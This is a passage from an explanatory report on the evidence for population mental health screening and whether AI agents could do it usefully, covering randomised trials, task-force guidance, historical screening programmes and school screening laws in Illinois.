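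Commenting on the GET.FEEDBACK.GP results, Peter Roy-Byrne, a psychiatrist at the University of Washington, said that screening can help only if patients who test positive get effective treatment. He added that this depends heavily on the doctor's skills and time and on access to specialists, none of which the trial changed.

These findings are relevant to AI systems because the PHQ-9 is about as accurate as they are. The USPSTF puts the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity at 85 percent each against a diagnostic interview. Lorenzoni and colleagues' pipeline had similar figures, though only against a questionnaire. There is little reason to expect a better result from an AI system of that accuracy if it sent people the same kind of message.

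### Soldiers back from Afghanistan

*Post-deployment screening for mental disorders and tailored advice about help-seeking* (Rona, Burdett and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of these trials. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands already screened troops returning from deployment, but nobody had tested the practice in a randomised trial. Britain had no such programme, so its forces could provide a comparison group.

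The trial included 10,190 soldiers and Royal Marines in 434 platoons, and the researchers randomised whole platoons so that comrades would get the same treatment. Six to 12 weeks after coming home, participants answered questions on a laptop about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, anxiety and alcohol. In the screening group, the software offered each person individual advice to see a medical officer, see a welfare officer or seek no help. The comparison group answered the same questions but received only general advice about where to find support. The researchers followed up both groups 10 to 24 months later.

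The last column of the table gives the odds of each problem in the screening group divided by the odds in the comparison group, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Problem at follow-up | Individual advice | General advice | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 10.9% | 11.5% | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.14) |
| Probable depression or anxiety | 6.2% | 6.4% | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.16) |
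| Alcohol misuse | 11.6% | 12.2% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.06) |

Rona and colleagues conclude that the screening was ineffective, but the trial had less chance of finding a benefit than its size suggests. Only about 300 people in the screening group, or 5 percent, had a probable disorder other than alcohol misuse when they took the test. About half of such people recovered by follow-up anyway. Curing the rest would have reduced the share with a probable disorder at follow-up from about 12.5 to 10 percent, an odds ratio of roughly 0.76. The trial's interval for that combined outcome was 0.79 to 1.16, which only just rules out complete success, so the trial could easily have missed a more realistic benefit.

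The figures on seeking help are more informative. Among people with a probable disorder at the start, 33 percent of the screening group and 36 percent of the comparison group had recently seen a mental health professional at follow-up. If the advice doesn't lead more people to seek help, it is hard to see how it could make many of them better.

One reason may be that participants could choose whether to see the advice. An ethics committee required this, and 35 percent of the screening group declined the advice. But among those with symptoms of PTSD, depression or anxiety, only about one in six declined, and those who read the advice were no more likely to seek help than the comparison group.

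Most of the people who were unwell at follow-up had shown no symptoms at the first test. A cheap AI agent could test people every month, which supporters might offer as a solution. Monthly testing would find more new cases, but it would also produce new false positives each month and pick up many short episodes that would have passed without treatment. Rona and colleagues say that only another trial could show whether repeated screening with face-to-face interviews works better. They also note that in one American study, three-quarters of the soldiers referred after screening contacted a health provider, but 40 percent then attended only one or two sessions.

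An outside commentator quoted in Medical Xpress' *Post-deployment screening with tailored advice does not help reduce mental health disorders* (2017) had a different objection, that even service personnel who sought help had no guarantee of an evidence-based treatment. On this view, the British trial's result may reflect the care on offer more than the screening. An operator of an AI programme would face the same difficulty, since it would usually refer people to services it doesn't run.

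### Screening with and without follow-up calls

The ED-SAFE study shows what follow-up can add to screening. In this non-randomised study, reported in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017), emergency departments at eight American hospitals began with usual care, then asked every patient about suicide risk, and finally combined this screening with extra help.

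The extra help included a further risk assessment by the doctor, a safety plan and up to seven phone calls over the following year. Callers discussed risks, goals and treatment with the patient, and could also speak to a relative or partner. The researchers followed 1,376 patients who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the week before their visit.

| | Usual care | Screening | Screening and follow-up |
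|---|---|---|---|
| Patients followed | 497 | 377 | 502 |
| Attempted suicide within a year | 22.9% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Attempts per patient | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Deaths by suicide | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Screening alone made almost no difference. With follow-up, patients made about 30 percent fewer suicide attempts than under usual care. Miller and colleagues calculate that the hospitals would need to offer the full programme to 22 patients to keep one from attempting suicide. The evidence is borderline, since the 95 percent interval runs from about half as many attempts to no change. Something else that changed between the phases could also explain the reduction, although the researchers adjusted for differences among the patients and found no sign of a trend over time. There were five deaths, too few to compare between the phases.

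The follow-up study also gives better evidence for the phone calls than against screening, because clinicians had already identified everyone in it as being at risk, including during the usual-care phase. It included few of the patients who might gain most from universal screening, those whom clinicians would otherwise have missed.

The hospitals delivered the programme inconsistently. Records showed that doctors used the standard risk assessment with only about 4 percent of patients, and 39 percent of patients never completed a call. Nine of the ten callers were psychologists or psychology fellows, so a national programme on this model would need a large, highly trained workforce.

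An AI agent could make such calls much more cheaply, and this may be a better use of agents than flagging more people. But none of the four studies used an agent to screen people or to stay in touch with them afterwards. The closest was DISCOVER's software, which scored a fixed questionnaire and assembled a message. A fair test would randomly assign people to an agent-run programme or to ordinary care, give both groups the same access to clinicians, and compare recoveries, suicide attempts and harms a year later.

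### Five times as many flags at Parkland

Parkland Health, a large Dallas health system that treats many poor and uninsured patients, began universal suicide screening in February 2015. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 5.2 million visits and hospital stays there in the five years before and five years after screening began.

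Staff identified suicide risk in 0.7 percent of these encounters before the change and 3.5 percent afterwards. In outpatient clinics the figure rose fortyfold, from 0.04 to 1.6 percent. Some of the overall increase may have come from repeat visits and from the 2018 closure of another psychiatric facility in the area, which sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland.

The study shows that a busy health system with limited money can ask nearly everyone about suicide. Detection rose most, in relative terms, among older people, Black patients, divorced, separated or widowed people, and those who paid for their own care or relied on charity. Asking everyone directly may therefore reach patients with little past care, whom models trained on health records often miss. But detection stayed below 1 percent among Spanish-speaking patients, possibly because of language or cultural barriers.

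A fivefold rise in identification doesn't show that fewer people died, because asking more people produces more flags whether or not the flags are right. Some of the extra patients flagged would never have attempted suicide, and some may already have been getting help. For the rest, the result depends on what staff did next. If Parkland had the same number of encounters in each five-year period, flagged encounters rose from about 18,000 to 91,000, and someone had to respond to each one. The researchers say the resources needed for this deserve careful study.

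Detection rose similarly in ED-SAFE. According to *Improving Suicide Risk Screening and Detection in the Emergency Department*, the share of visits with a recorded screening rose from 26 to 84 percent over the three phases, and the share in which staff detected risk rose from 2.9 to 5.7 percent. Among the patients the researchers followed, however, suicide attempts fell clearly only after the calls began.

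To find out whether screening at Parkland prevented deaths, researchers would need to link its patients to death records and compare them with patients at similar health systems that didn't introduce universal screening. They would also need very many patients, as with REACH VET.

### Why the American and Canadian task forces disagree

USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression, with a B grade, and concludes with moderate certainty that the net benefit is moderate. It finds the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk. Its March 2026 summary, *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*, repeats both positions.

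The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care reached the opposite conclusion on depression. Its *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) recommends against giving all adults a questionnaire with a cut-off score, because the evidence suggests "little to no effect" on health. The recommendation does not apply to people who have had depression or whose doctor suspects it. Doctors can still ask patients how they feel and investigate if something seems wrong.

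Part of the disagreement is about what counts as screening. The American review covered 17 trials with 18,437 participants, but only four trials had an unscreened comparison group. In the others, everyone took the test and only the intervention group's clinicians learned the results. Most of the programmes also included other support, such as staff who helped manage patients' care.

Across eight of these trials, the odds of being depressed about six months later were 40 percent lower with the programme. If 20 percent of the comparison group were depressed, about 13 percent of the programme group would be. But the review found no clear benefit in the average severity of symptoms. Women made up 93 percent of the participants across the 17 trials, and seven of the trials covered only pregnant women or new mothers. The results may therefore not hold for men.

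The USPSTF treats this as evidence for screening within a well-run service. It says clinics need adequate systems and staff to diagnose and treat the people they flag, and warns that inadequate follow-up may cause harm. The narrower Canadian question is whether routinely giving out a questionnaire improves on ordinary care. The American trials cannot answer it, because the extra support may have produced most of the benefit. DISCOVER and GET.FEEDBACK.GP, both published after the American recommendation, varied only who learned the screening result and found no significant benefit.

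The two bodies also treat resource use differently. USPSTF explicitly leaves the cost of a service out of its assessment. CMAJ Podcasts' *Depression guideline*, from the journal that published the Canadian guideline, lists strain on limited mental health services among the task force's concerns, along with false positives and overdiagnosis. A test with many false positives is harder to justify in a country that takes clinicians' time into account.

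The Canadian recommendation is "strong", although the task force rates the certainty of its evidence as "very low". This combination makes sense only if those who want to screen healthy people have to prove that screening helps. Someone who thinks untreated depression is the greater danger could decide, given the same uncertainty, to screen while better trials are under way.

Neither recommendation offers much support for an AI programme that only sends out results. The American case for screening depends on diagnosing and treating the people who are flagged, so an operator relying on it would have to provide both.

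### Distress, labels and unnecessary treatment

Many trials of screening have not looked for harm. The USPSTF found only one depression screening trial that specifically evaluated harm. It included 462 new mothers and found no adverse events. Critics worry that flagging people could frighten them, give healthy people a psychiatric label, or lead to treatment they don't need.

Sikorski and colleagues used the DISCOVER data to check for several of these harms. Interviewers phoned 820 of the participants in the analysis a few days after the test, and 37 percent did not meet the criteria for major depression. Six months later, fewer than 5 percent of each group had been diagnosed with depression despite not meeting the criteria, and 7 to 8 percent had started treatment. Neither outcome was more common among people who saw their result than among people who didn't.

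The researchers overstate their result when they say it refutes the most prominent criticism of online screening, because the messages hardly changed what anyone did. If a programme did get flagged people into treatment, many of the false positives would probably be treated too. Treatment has risks. In studies the USPSTF reviewed, 0.7 percent of people taking newer antidepressants attempted suicide, compared with 0.3 percent of those taking a placebo.

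More worryingly, in DISCOVER, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent after a month for 12.3 percent of those who received the standard message, 8.1 percent of those who received the tailored one and 6.4 percent of those who received none. By six months, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

This result may be due to chance. Sikorski and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, and if these were independent, the probability of at least one result this extreme by chance would be about 15 percent. They also have no good explanation for why only the standard message would do harm. But if the effect were real and applied to the 186,250 people flagged in the earlier million-person example, about 11,000 more of them would have worse suicidal thoughts a month later. An operator could test for this cheaply by delaying the message for a random group.

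Complaints would be a poor way to detect such harm. When interviewers asked DISCOVER participants about negative effects, only 1 percent mentioned any. Because everyone in the trial had answered the same questions, any distress the questions caused would not show up as a difference between groups either.

Even a mild response to a flag can do harm. USPSTF describes a trial of 18,882 adults whose answers to the PHQ-9's ninth question suggested a raised risk of suicide. Those offered a low-intensity online course in coping skills attempted suicide at a 29 percent higher rate than those who received usual care. Offering a care manager made no clear difference. The trial weakens Seyedsalehi and Fazel's argument about suicide prediction, that a low PPV may be acceptable when the response is harmless. An automated programme might use a cheap response like an online course, and its operator would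 need to test whether it was harmless.

The British military trial found no evidence that its advice caused anxiety or stress. It did not measure overdiagnosis, a harm better known from screening infants for the childhood cancer neuroblastoma. Its automated triage directed 16 people to informal support when it should have told them to see a doctor, because the researchers had mistakenly set the software to require six symptoms of depression instead of five.

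## Earlier mass screening of recruits, sickle cell carriers and infants

Governments have often screened whole populations without waiting for a randomised trial. In the Second World War, the American military rejected almost two million men on psychiatric and related grounds. Around 1970, American states and the armed forces began testing people for the sickle cell gene, and from 1985 Japan tested most of its infants for a rare cancer. An AI programme could repeat the mistakes made in all three cases. By contrast, newborn testing for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain, began in 1961 and succeeded.

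### A few minutes with a psychiatrist

The American military wanted to avoid a repeat of the psychiatric casualties of the First World War. The Army's official history, *Physical Standards in World War II* (Foster, Hellman and colleagues, 1967), reports that by 1940 the government had paid nearly $642 million in claims for psychiatric cases from that war. Many psychiatrists believed that breakdowns came from lasting weaknesses in the person and that careful selection could therefore prevent most of them.

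According to *War & Military Mental Health* (Pols and Oak, 2007), the psychoanalyst Harry Stack Sullivan joined the draft system as a consultant in December 1940. He wanted to exclude neurotic and "maladjusted" men as well as those with a mental illness, because he believed that a man who had failed to adjust to American society would never adjust to the army.

The examinations were far too short for such a judgment. Cardona and Ritchie report in *Psychological Screening of Recruits Prior to Accession in the US Military* that psychiatrists saw about 50 men a day for some six minutes each, and often spent only two or three minutes on a man with good school and work records. There were too few psychiatrists, so general physicians did many of the examinations.

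From October 1943, the draft authorities tried to make up for the short interviews by gathering records. Field agents collected information about each man from doctors, employers, schools and social agencies, and sent it to the examiners without his knowledge. Many of the forms arrived incomplete, and the complete ones were too long to be useful.

The Army also developed a 23-item questionnaire, the Neuropsychiatric Screening Adjunct. It picked out about 80 percent of the men whom psychiatrists diagnosed as psychoneurotic, a term that then covered anxiety and similar disorders. But the Surgeon General's office found that the scores predicted later psychiatric disability poorly. Most studies of language models that read patients' writing have not tested whether the models' results predict later disability.

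### Two million rejections

Pols and Oak report that almost two million men were excluded between 1941 and 1944, or 12 percent of those examined, about six times the rejection rate of the First World War. The official history's similar figure of 1,992,950 includes men rejected for mental and educational deficiency, so the number rejected for psychiatric reasons alone was probably lower.

Many men who passed the screening still broke down. The Army discharged 379,486 people for psychiatric reasons between 1942 and 1945, which was 45 percent of all its disability discharges. It discharged another 356,000 for inaptness, failure to adapt or bed-wetting.

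Pols and Oak also report that the rate of war neurosis in the Second World War was at least double that in the First. This comparison probably makes the screening look worse than it was, because the fighting differed between the wars. The Army Service Forces (ASF, 1943) reported that psychiatric admissions in North Africa may briefly have exceeded 150 per 1,000 men a year. In 1918, the rate was about 140 in all combat divisions and 210 in those on the battle line. The rates among troops in heavy fighting may therefore have been similar in the two wars. Even so, screening was meant to prevent breakdowns, and it had no obvious benefit for these troops.

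The psychiatric standards also gave officials a way to exclude people for other reasons. Military leaders especially wanted to detect gay men, whom they could court-martial. The National Park Service's *Unfit for Service* explains that examiners could apply the standards in biased ways, which led to the disqualification of many Black and gay men. An AI agent told to look for "instability" could be abused in the same way, because an operator can apply such a vague word to almost anyone.

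By 1944 the military was short of men, and in April the War Department told examiners to accept anyone with a "reasonable chance" of adjusting to military life. The official history describes a looser standard rather than an end to screening, and the questionnaire was in use at all induction stations by the end of the year. Pols and Oak, however, write that General George Marshall abolished screening in 1944. After the war, psychiatric screening became part of the general medical examination and aimed to exclude only people with serious, obvious disorders.

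### Men accepted despite doubts

Mistaken rejections are hard to detect because nobody sees how the rejected men would have served. Some evidence came from the shortage of men, which led the military to take many it would earlier have refused. In 1965, two Navy researchers, Plag and Arthur, published a more deliberate test, in which the Navy kept 134 recruits it believed to be mentally unsuitable, trained them and sent them to the fleet.

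| Men accepted despite doubts | What happened to them | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Draftees whom examiners had wanted to reject (Pols and Oak) | 18% discharged on psychiatric grounds; 80% of the rest served satisfactorily | 92% satisfactory in the whole army |
| Men re-examined and accepted under the looser standard (Cardona and Ritchie) | 80% still serving after a year | None given |
| 134 Navy recruits (Plag and Arthur) | 72% still on active duty after two years | 86% of similar recruits |

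The wartime figures may be too favourable, because the Army probably took the milder cases first. The Navy study is fairer because it compared the doubtful recruits with others of the same age, aptitude and education. Rejecting all 134 doubtful recruits would have prevented about 38 failures, but it would also have excluded about 96 people who were still serving two years later. About 19 of the failures would have been expected in any group of this size. The doubts had some predictive value, because these recruits failed twice as often as the others, but the doubts were wrong about most individuals.

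*Some Applications of a Follow-Up Study to Psychiatric Standards for Mobilization*, a study of wartime soldiers, estimates that excluding every psychiatrically predisposed man would have deprived the Army of a million men who served without ever needing psychiatric admission. Many breakdowns would still have occurred, since men with no significant psychiatric problem when they joined accounted for about 35 percent of psychiatric admissions, excluding those for psychosis and mental deficiency.

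Some evidence also supports short interviews. *The Predictive Value of the Brief Psychiatric Interview* followed 944 Navy men for a year after interviewers had sorted them by symptom severity. The Navy lost 6.5 percent of the mild group for psychiatric reasons, 20.2 percent of the moderate group and 89.7 percent of the severe group. However, these men were already suspected of having symptoms, so the interviewers were not screening a mostly healthy population. The interviewers also recommended hospitalizing the severe group, which probably made discharge more likely.

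Hunt, Wittson and Burton (1950), in *A further validation of Naval neuropsychiatric screening*, found that when Navy training centres screened out more recruits, fewer of the rest later became psychiatric casualties. They urged caution in interpreting this result. It suggests that the screening removed some men who would have broken down, but the fall in casualties alone cannot show how many good sailors it also removed.

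The Army's own 1943 report helps reconcile the evidence. According to the report, examiners could readily recognise men who were already ill, and usually the few at highest risk, but could not tell which of the many men in between would become ill. Short interviews are therefore much better at detecting serious illness than at predicting who will develop it.

### Would longer interviews have helped?

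An AI agent would avoid several of the draft's problems. It could interview each person for an hour and read all the records that overwhelmed the wartime examiners. Its developers could also correct a mistake everywhere at once, whereas the Surgeon General had to keep sending new instructions to thousands of examiners. The draft is therefore weak evidence against using agents to detect depression that people already have.

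It is stronger evidence against using them to predict who will break down or become dangerous. In the follow-up study, only 5 percent of breakdowns occurred without apparent stress, and the main source of stress was usually military. Cardona and Ritchie add that the examiners could not assess the most important influences on a soldier's adjustment, including leadership, motivation, the job and unit he was given, and the stress he would face. Most of these lay in the future, so asking more questions at induction would have revealed little about them.

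Records can also make the effects of bad treatment look like personal weakness. Black soldiers, who served in segregated units, had high rates of psychiatric disorder. Pols and Oak attribute this mainly to their low status and the discrimination they faced in the Army. A model trained on those records could have learned to flag Black recruits as vulnerable, and the Army could have used those flags to justify excluding them.

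Later military programmes have relied more on observing people over time. In the Air Force programme that Cardona and Ritchie describe, recruits fill in a questionnaire on their second day of training, but the questionnaire produces only 20 percent of referrals for further mental health evaluation. The rest come from doctors, chaplains, job counsellors, commanders and others who meet the recruits in training. An AI agent would have to monitor people continuously to observe them for as long, which would be surveillance.

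British researchers also tested screening before deployment. For *Mental health screening in armed forces before the Iraq war* (2006), Rona, Hooper and colleagues followed 2,820 service personnel who had completed a questionnaire before the 2003 invasion. According to the British Psychological Society, fewer than 3.2 percent had PTSD symptoms at the start, so the researchers doubted that even a PTSD checklist would be worthwhile.

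By 1944 the Army needed many of the men it had turned away in the military draft. This also counts against a 1957 remark, cited by Schielen, that false positives may do little harm when tests select people for the armed forces.

### Sickle cell carriers treated as patients

The draft examiners often made wrong predictions. Sickle cell testing shows that even an accurate result can harm people if others misunderstand or misuse it. A child who inherits the sickle gene from both parents has sickle cell disease, a painful and dangerous blood disorder. Carriers, who inherit the gene from only one parent, have sickle cell trait and are usually healthy. Each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disease.

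Population testing for sickle cell disease began in the late 1960s under pressure from African American advocacy groups, according to *Newborn Screening for SCD in the USA and Canada*. The groups had good reason to want more attention for a serious disease with few treatments. Testing could tell carriers about the risk to their future children, but it could do little for the carriers' own health.

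Some states made sickle cell testing compulsory. *Precision health equity for racialized communities* describes a California law that required testing all Black children for the trait. It quotes the sociologist Troy Duster, who pointed out that more than 90 percent of the people identified in such programmes were only carriers. Duster also warned that screening for an incurable disorder can raise fears that the real aim is to stop people from having children.

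Carriers nevertheless faced some of the same restrictions as patients. At an Annual Academy of Sickle Cell and Thalassaemia (ASCAT) conference in the 2020s, the haematologist Biree Andemariam described how employers had barred people with the disease or the trait from certain jobs.

*Genomic medicine in the military* reports that in 1969 the Navy documented the deaths of four recruits with sickle cell trait during training at moderate altitude, then began testing all recruits. The deaths led to restrictions in 1970, when a military safety committee limited carriers' work in aviation, diving, special forces and high-altitude parachuting. Four deaths could justify an investigation, but measuring the added risk to carriers also required knowing how many had trained safely. In 1981, with the evidence increasingly contradictory, the Defense Department dropped the restrictions but told the services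 to keep testing.

Congress passed the National Sickle Cell Anemia Control Act in 1972. The Act supported education, counselling, research and treatment as well as testing. Participation in the programmes it funded had to be voluntary, which gave states a financial reason to move away from compulsory testing. The national programme later funded more than 250 screening programmes and 41 sickle cell centres and clinics.

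Testing newborns for sickle cell disease became much more useful once doctors could act on the result. By 1973, the materials to test a newborn's blood cost about three cents, and one technician could process up to 500 samples a day, according to *Newborn Screening for Hemoglobinopathies and Thalassemias*. But the strongest reason to test every newborn came in 1986, when a trial described in *Advances and Gaps in Global Newborn Screening for Sickle Cell Disease* showed that penicillin twice a day saved the lives of young children with the disease. The following year, a National Institutes of Health conference recommended testing all newborns.

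A flag for depression is less certain than a sickle cell result. An employer who treated it as a diagnosis would repeat the mistake made about carriers, and would usually also be wrong about the person's health, because most flags in a general population are false. Unlike carrier status, depression is often temporary, so a flag could stay on someone's record after the depression had passed.

An AI agent could explain people's results in plain language and answer their questions for as long as they liked, which might keep some of them from confusing being a carrier with having the disease. But a better explanation to recruits would not have lifted the military's restrictions, because the military set them itself. Preventing this kind of harm requires limits on who can see a result and how they can use it.

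### Harmless tumours in Japanese infants

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of immature nerve cells that mostly affects young children. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) describes how the city of Kyoto began testing infants in 1973 and Japan extended the programme nationally in the mid-1980s. Parents provided a urine sample from their baby at six months, and laboratories checked it for two substances that the tumours produce. The test was painless, and about 90 percent of families took part in 2001.

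A 1984 study reported that survival among Kyoto's neuroblastoma patients had risen from 17.1 to 72.2 percent after screening began. But survival rates can rise even if screening saves nobody, because the test may find tumours that would never have caused illness. The following hypothetical figures produce almost the same rise without any lives saved.

| | Before screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
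| Children with dangerous tumours | 100 | 100 |
| Children found to have harmless tumours | 0 | 200 |
| Survivors | 17 | 217 |
| Survival rate | 17% | 72% |
| Deaths | 83 | 83 |

*Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* explains that some of the tumours found by screening in Japan were harmless and would have shrunk or matured unnoticed. This was overdiagnosis, and treating such a tumour exposes a child to risk without benefit.

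Researchers can avoid the problem with survival rates by counting deaths among all children, diagnosed or not. *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality* reports that studies in Germany and Quebec did this and found that screening infants did not reduce deaths from neuroblastoma. Studies in Japan had given inconsistent results. The Japanese government halted its screening programme in 2003, and most municipalities stopped testing during the following year.

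Hisashige (2014), in *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*, notes that laboratories switched to a more precise test around 1990. The change did not save the programme. Greater accuracy can reduce false positives, but it doesn't prevent overdiagnosis, because overdiagnosed tumours are real.

The long delay in finding out whether neuroblastoma screening worked was avoidable. In *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?*, Estève, Parker and colleagues (1995) noted that Japan had screened five million children and still did not know whether screening had benefited them. Screening at 12 and 18 months might cause less overdiagnosis, but they estimated that it would not reduce deaths by much more than 25 percent. A proper evaluation would have to recruit half a million children a year for five to seven years and follow an equal number of unscreened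 children. Japan had screened enough children for a study of roughly that size, but had not planned a comparison group from the start.

Operators who judged an AI programme by the recovery rate of the people it flagged could be misled in the same way. Finding more cases of mild, short-lived depression would raise that rate even if the programme had helped nobody.

The comparison with neuroblastoma has limits. A harmless tumour causes no symptoms, but a depressive episode that will soon lift can still be miserable, so treatment may be worthwhile. An agent could also check flagged people again a few weeks later and refer only those who were still unwell. This would reduce overdiagnosis with little harm, provided that anyone in immediate danger got help without waiting. Overdiagnosis of depression would be harder to distinguish from ordinary false positives, however, because no laboratory test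 can confirm depression in the way that examining a tumour under a microscope can confirm cancer.

### Why newborn testing for phenylketonuria worked

People with phenylketonuria (PKU) cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein, so it builds up in the body and damages the developing brain. *The Use of Whole Genome and Exome Sequencing for Newborn Screening* describes how screening became possible. In 1954, doctors reported that a child with PKU had improved on a diet low in phenylalanine. Robert Guthrie, an American physician and microbiologist, developed a fast and accurate blood test in 1958, and by 1961 staff could collect samples as dried blood spots on filter paper. New York began screening that year, and in 1963 Massachusetts became the first state to require it.

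Howell (2021) explains in *Ethical Issues Surrounding Newborn Screening* that the PKU diet has to start very early, so doctors cannot wait for symptoms. Babies who start it in time can develop normally instead of becoming severely disabled. PKU screening therefore met the most important of Wilson and Jungner's conditions: the test was accurate, the disease had an early stage at which treatment works, and doctors could provide that treatment.

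Screening newborns for PKU succeeded even though the disease is rare. Suppose one baby in 10,000 has PKU, and the test finds every case but wrongly flags one healthy baby in 1,000. It would flag about ten healthy babies for each one with PKU, a PPV of 9 percent. This is acceptable because further blood tests can quickly identify the babies who need the diet. Parents may wait anxiously, but a false flag does not have to lead to years of treatment.

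| | PKU | Depression, with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | A substance that damages the brain | What people say, write or do |
| How staff check a flag | More blood tests | An interview with a clinician |
| What treatment does | Prevents severe disability if it starts early | Helps some people, while others recover without it |
| Why screen before people seek help | Damage begins before symptoms are obvious | Many people have symptoms but no diagnosis |

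Supporters of AI screening can fairly point out that PKU testing also met opposition. Levy (2021), in *Robert Guthrie and the Trials and Tribulations of Newborn Screening*, describes how Guthrie overcame strong resistance to compulsory testing from prominent physicians and medical societies. Newborn screening has since expanded to many other disorders, and *The Progress and Future of US Newborn Screening* estimates that it now identifies about 15,000 American babies a year with conditions that doctors can treat early.

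PKU screening also shows that compulsory screening can be justified. A newborn cannot consent, a delay can cause permanent harm, and the baby being tested is the one who benefits. The case for compulsory depression screening is much weaker, because most adults can decide for themselves and the trials have not shown that being flagged is enough to make people better off.

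## Mental health questionnaires in schools and the dispute over consent

Schoolchildren are between newborns and adults in their ability to consent to a test. A 15-year-old can understand a question about suicidal thoughts and may not want a parent to read the answer, but American law mostly leaves the decision about testing to parents. Under opt-in (active) consent, a school tests only the children whose parents have agreed. Under opt-out (passive) consent, it tests every child whose parents have not refused, including children whose parents never saw the school's letter.

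### TeenScreen

The dispute became national in the 2000s with TeenScreen, which Columbia University developed from research by the child psychiatrist David Shaffer. Students filled in a short questionnaire about mood, anxiety, drug use and suicidal thoughts. A mental health professional then interviewed those who scored above the threshold, and staff contacted the parents of students who seemed to need more help. In 2003 a presidential commission named TeenScreen a model programme, and by 2011 it had more than 2,000 sites in schools, clinics and other places.

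Shaffer and colleagues published the main test of the questionnaire's accuracy in 2004. Among New York high school students, it had a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 83 percent for high suicide risk. Of the students it flagged, 16 percent were at high risk, which implies a rate of about 4 percent among all the students. The programme therefore depended on the interview that followed. In the programme's favour, a 2009 study by Scott and colleagues found that about a third of students with significant mental health problems were identified only through the screening and had not been noticed by school staff.

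Another worry was that asking teenagers about suicide might put the idea in their heads. Gould and colleagues tested this in a 2005 randomised trial of 2,342 students. Half got a questionnaire with suicide questions, and half got the same questionnaire without them. The first group was no more distressed afterwards than the second. The German and British screening trials could not have shown this. But nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of whether TeenScreen as a whole prevented suicides.

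Some TeenScreen sites used passive consent, and this led to a lawsuit. In 2005 the parents of a student at Penn High School in Indiana sued the school district and the local mental health centre that had helped run the test. They said that they had never agreed to it, and that staff had presented the screening result as a diagnosis by telling their daughter she had obsessive-compulsive disorder and social anxiety disorder.

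Critics also accused the programme of finding customers for drug companies. They pointed to Shaffer's past consulting for the industry and to the presidential commission's praise for an industry-funded medication programme in Texas. TeenScreen's defenders replied that it took no money from drug companies and recommended no particular treatment. Even without industry money, a programme that flags more teenagers will send more of them to doctors who prescribe antidepressants. In 2004 American regulators ordered a warning on antidepressants about suicidal thoughts in young people, so parents had some reason to ask how many healthy students would end up taking them. Columbia closed TeenScreen in November 2012.

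### Annual screening in Illinois

Illinois has since revived the idea on a larger scale. Public Act 104-0032 requires school districts to offer every student in grades 3 to 12, roughly ages 8 to 18, a mental health screening at least once a year, starting in the 2027–28 school year. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Illinois rolls out universal mental health screenings in public schools* describes Illinois as the first state to do this. The statute, Illinois General Assembly's *Mental health screenings*, limits the duty to years when the state has obtained a free tool that students can fill in themselves. It also requires the state's education board to publish model procedures that include an opt-out.

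Illinois State Board of Education's *Universal Mental Health Screening Public Act 104-0032 Frequently Asked Questions* argues for screening in schools because nearly all children have to attend, and because poorer students and students of colour are more likely than others to depend on schools for mental health support. It adds that the result is not a diagnosis and that the law does not require schools to send data to anyone outside. Illinois AAP, the state's paediatricians' association, gives parents a similar account in *Universal Mental Health Screening in Illinois Public Schools* (2025), which calls participation "completely voluntary" and lists the likely subjects, including mood, sleep, safety and stress at home.

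The board published its main guidance in August 2026. Illinois State Board of Education's *Universal Mental Health Screening Non-Regulatory Guidance for School Districts* (2026) separates permission to take part from permission to use, store or share the result. A parent who lets a child answer the questions has not thereby agreed to counselling, or to a school telling an outside clinic what the child said. Where the state's mental health confidentiality law covers a record, consent to share it must be in writing and must name:

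- who will receive the information
- why they need it
- what kind of information it is
- the right to inspect and copy it
- what happens if the person refuses
- when the consent expires
- the right to withdraw it

The rule that blanket consent is invalid is a good model for any screening programme, because most of the harm in the sickle cell programmes came from how other people used the results.

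The guidance is less clear on how to get permission for the test itself. Districts may choose opt-in or opt-out, but the guidance suggests that opt-in may be more appropriate when a screening resembles a clinical evaluation, for example because it includes questions about depression, trauma or suicide. The board's own criteria require qualifying tools to cover trauma and self-harm, so every qualifying tool has at least one feature that favours opt-in.

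A review by Lurie Children's Hospital, included in the guidance, found no self-report questionnaire that precisely fits the law, but it suggested four that schools might consider.

| Questionnaire | Free or cheap | Children aged 8 to 11 can answer it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| BESS-3 | No | Yes |
| mySAEBRS | No | Yes |
| PSC-17 | Yes | Maybe |
| SDQ | Yes | No |

The state could pay for one of the first two and give it to schools, so this is mainly a matter of money.

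Follow-up could cost much more. In a school of 1,000 students where 4 percent were at high risk, a test as accurate as TeenScreen's would flag about 193 students, 163 of them wrongly. NAMI Chicago's *From Reactive to Proactive* acknowledges that mental health staff are already overworked but argues that screening could help distribute cases better. That is optimistic for a school that would first have to interview almost a fifth of its students. The state guidance notes that a flag does not by itself oblige a district to provide or pay for any service.

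Manhattan Institute's *Universal Mental Health Screening in Schools* (2026) recommends banning universal mental health screening in schools. It argues that such screening does not reduce mental illness, produces very many false positives, and has fewer protections in schools than in clinics. The objection about false positives is sound, and the randomised trials of adults give little reason to expect much benefit from a questionnaire alone. But those trials did not test a programme in which a professional interviews every flagged child, and a ban would make it hard to find out whether such a programme works.

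### What the two federal laws require

The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) limits what schools may ask. It covers surveys on eight subjects:

- political beliefs
- mental or psychological problems of the student or family
- sexual behaviour or attitudes
- illegal, antisocial, self-incriminating or demeaning behaviour
- criticism of close relatives
- confidential relationships, such as those with doctors, lawyers and ministers
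- religion
- income

A mental health questionnaire falls under the second of these, and a question about stress at home may also lead a child to criticise a parent.

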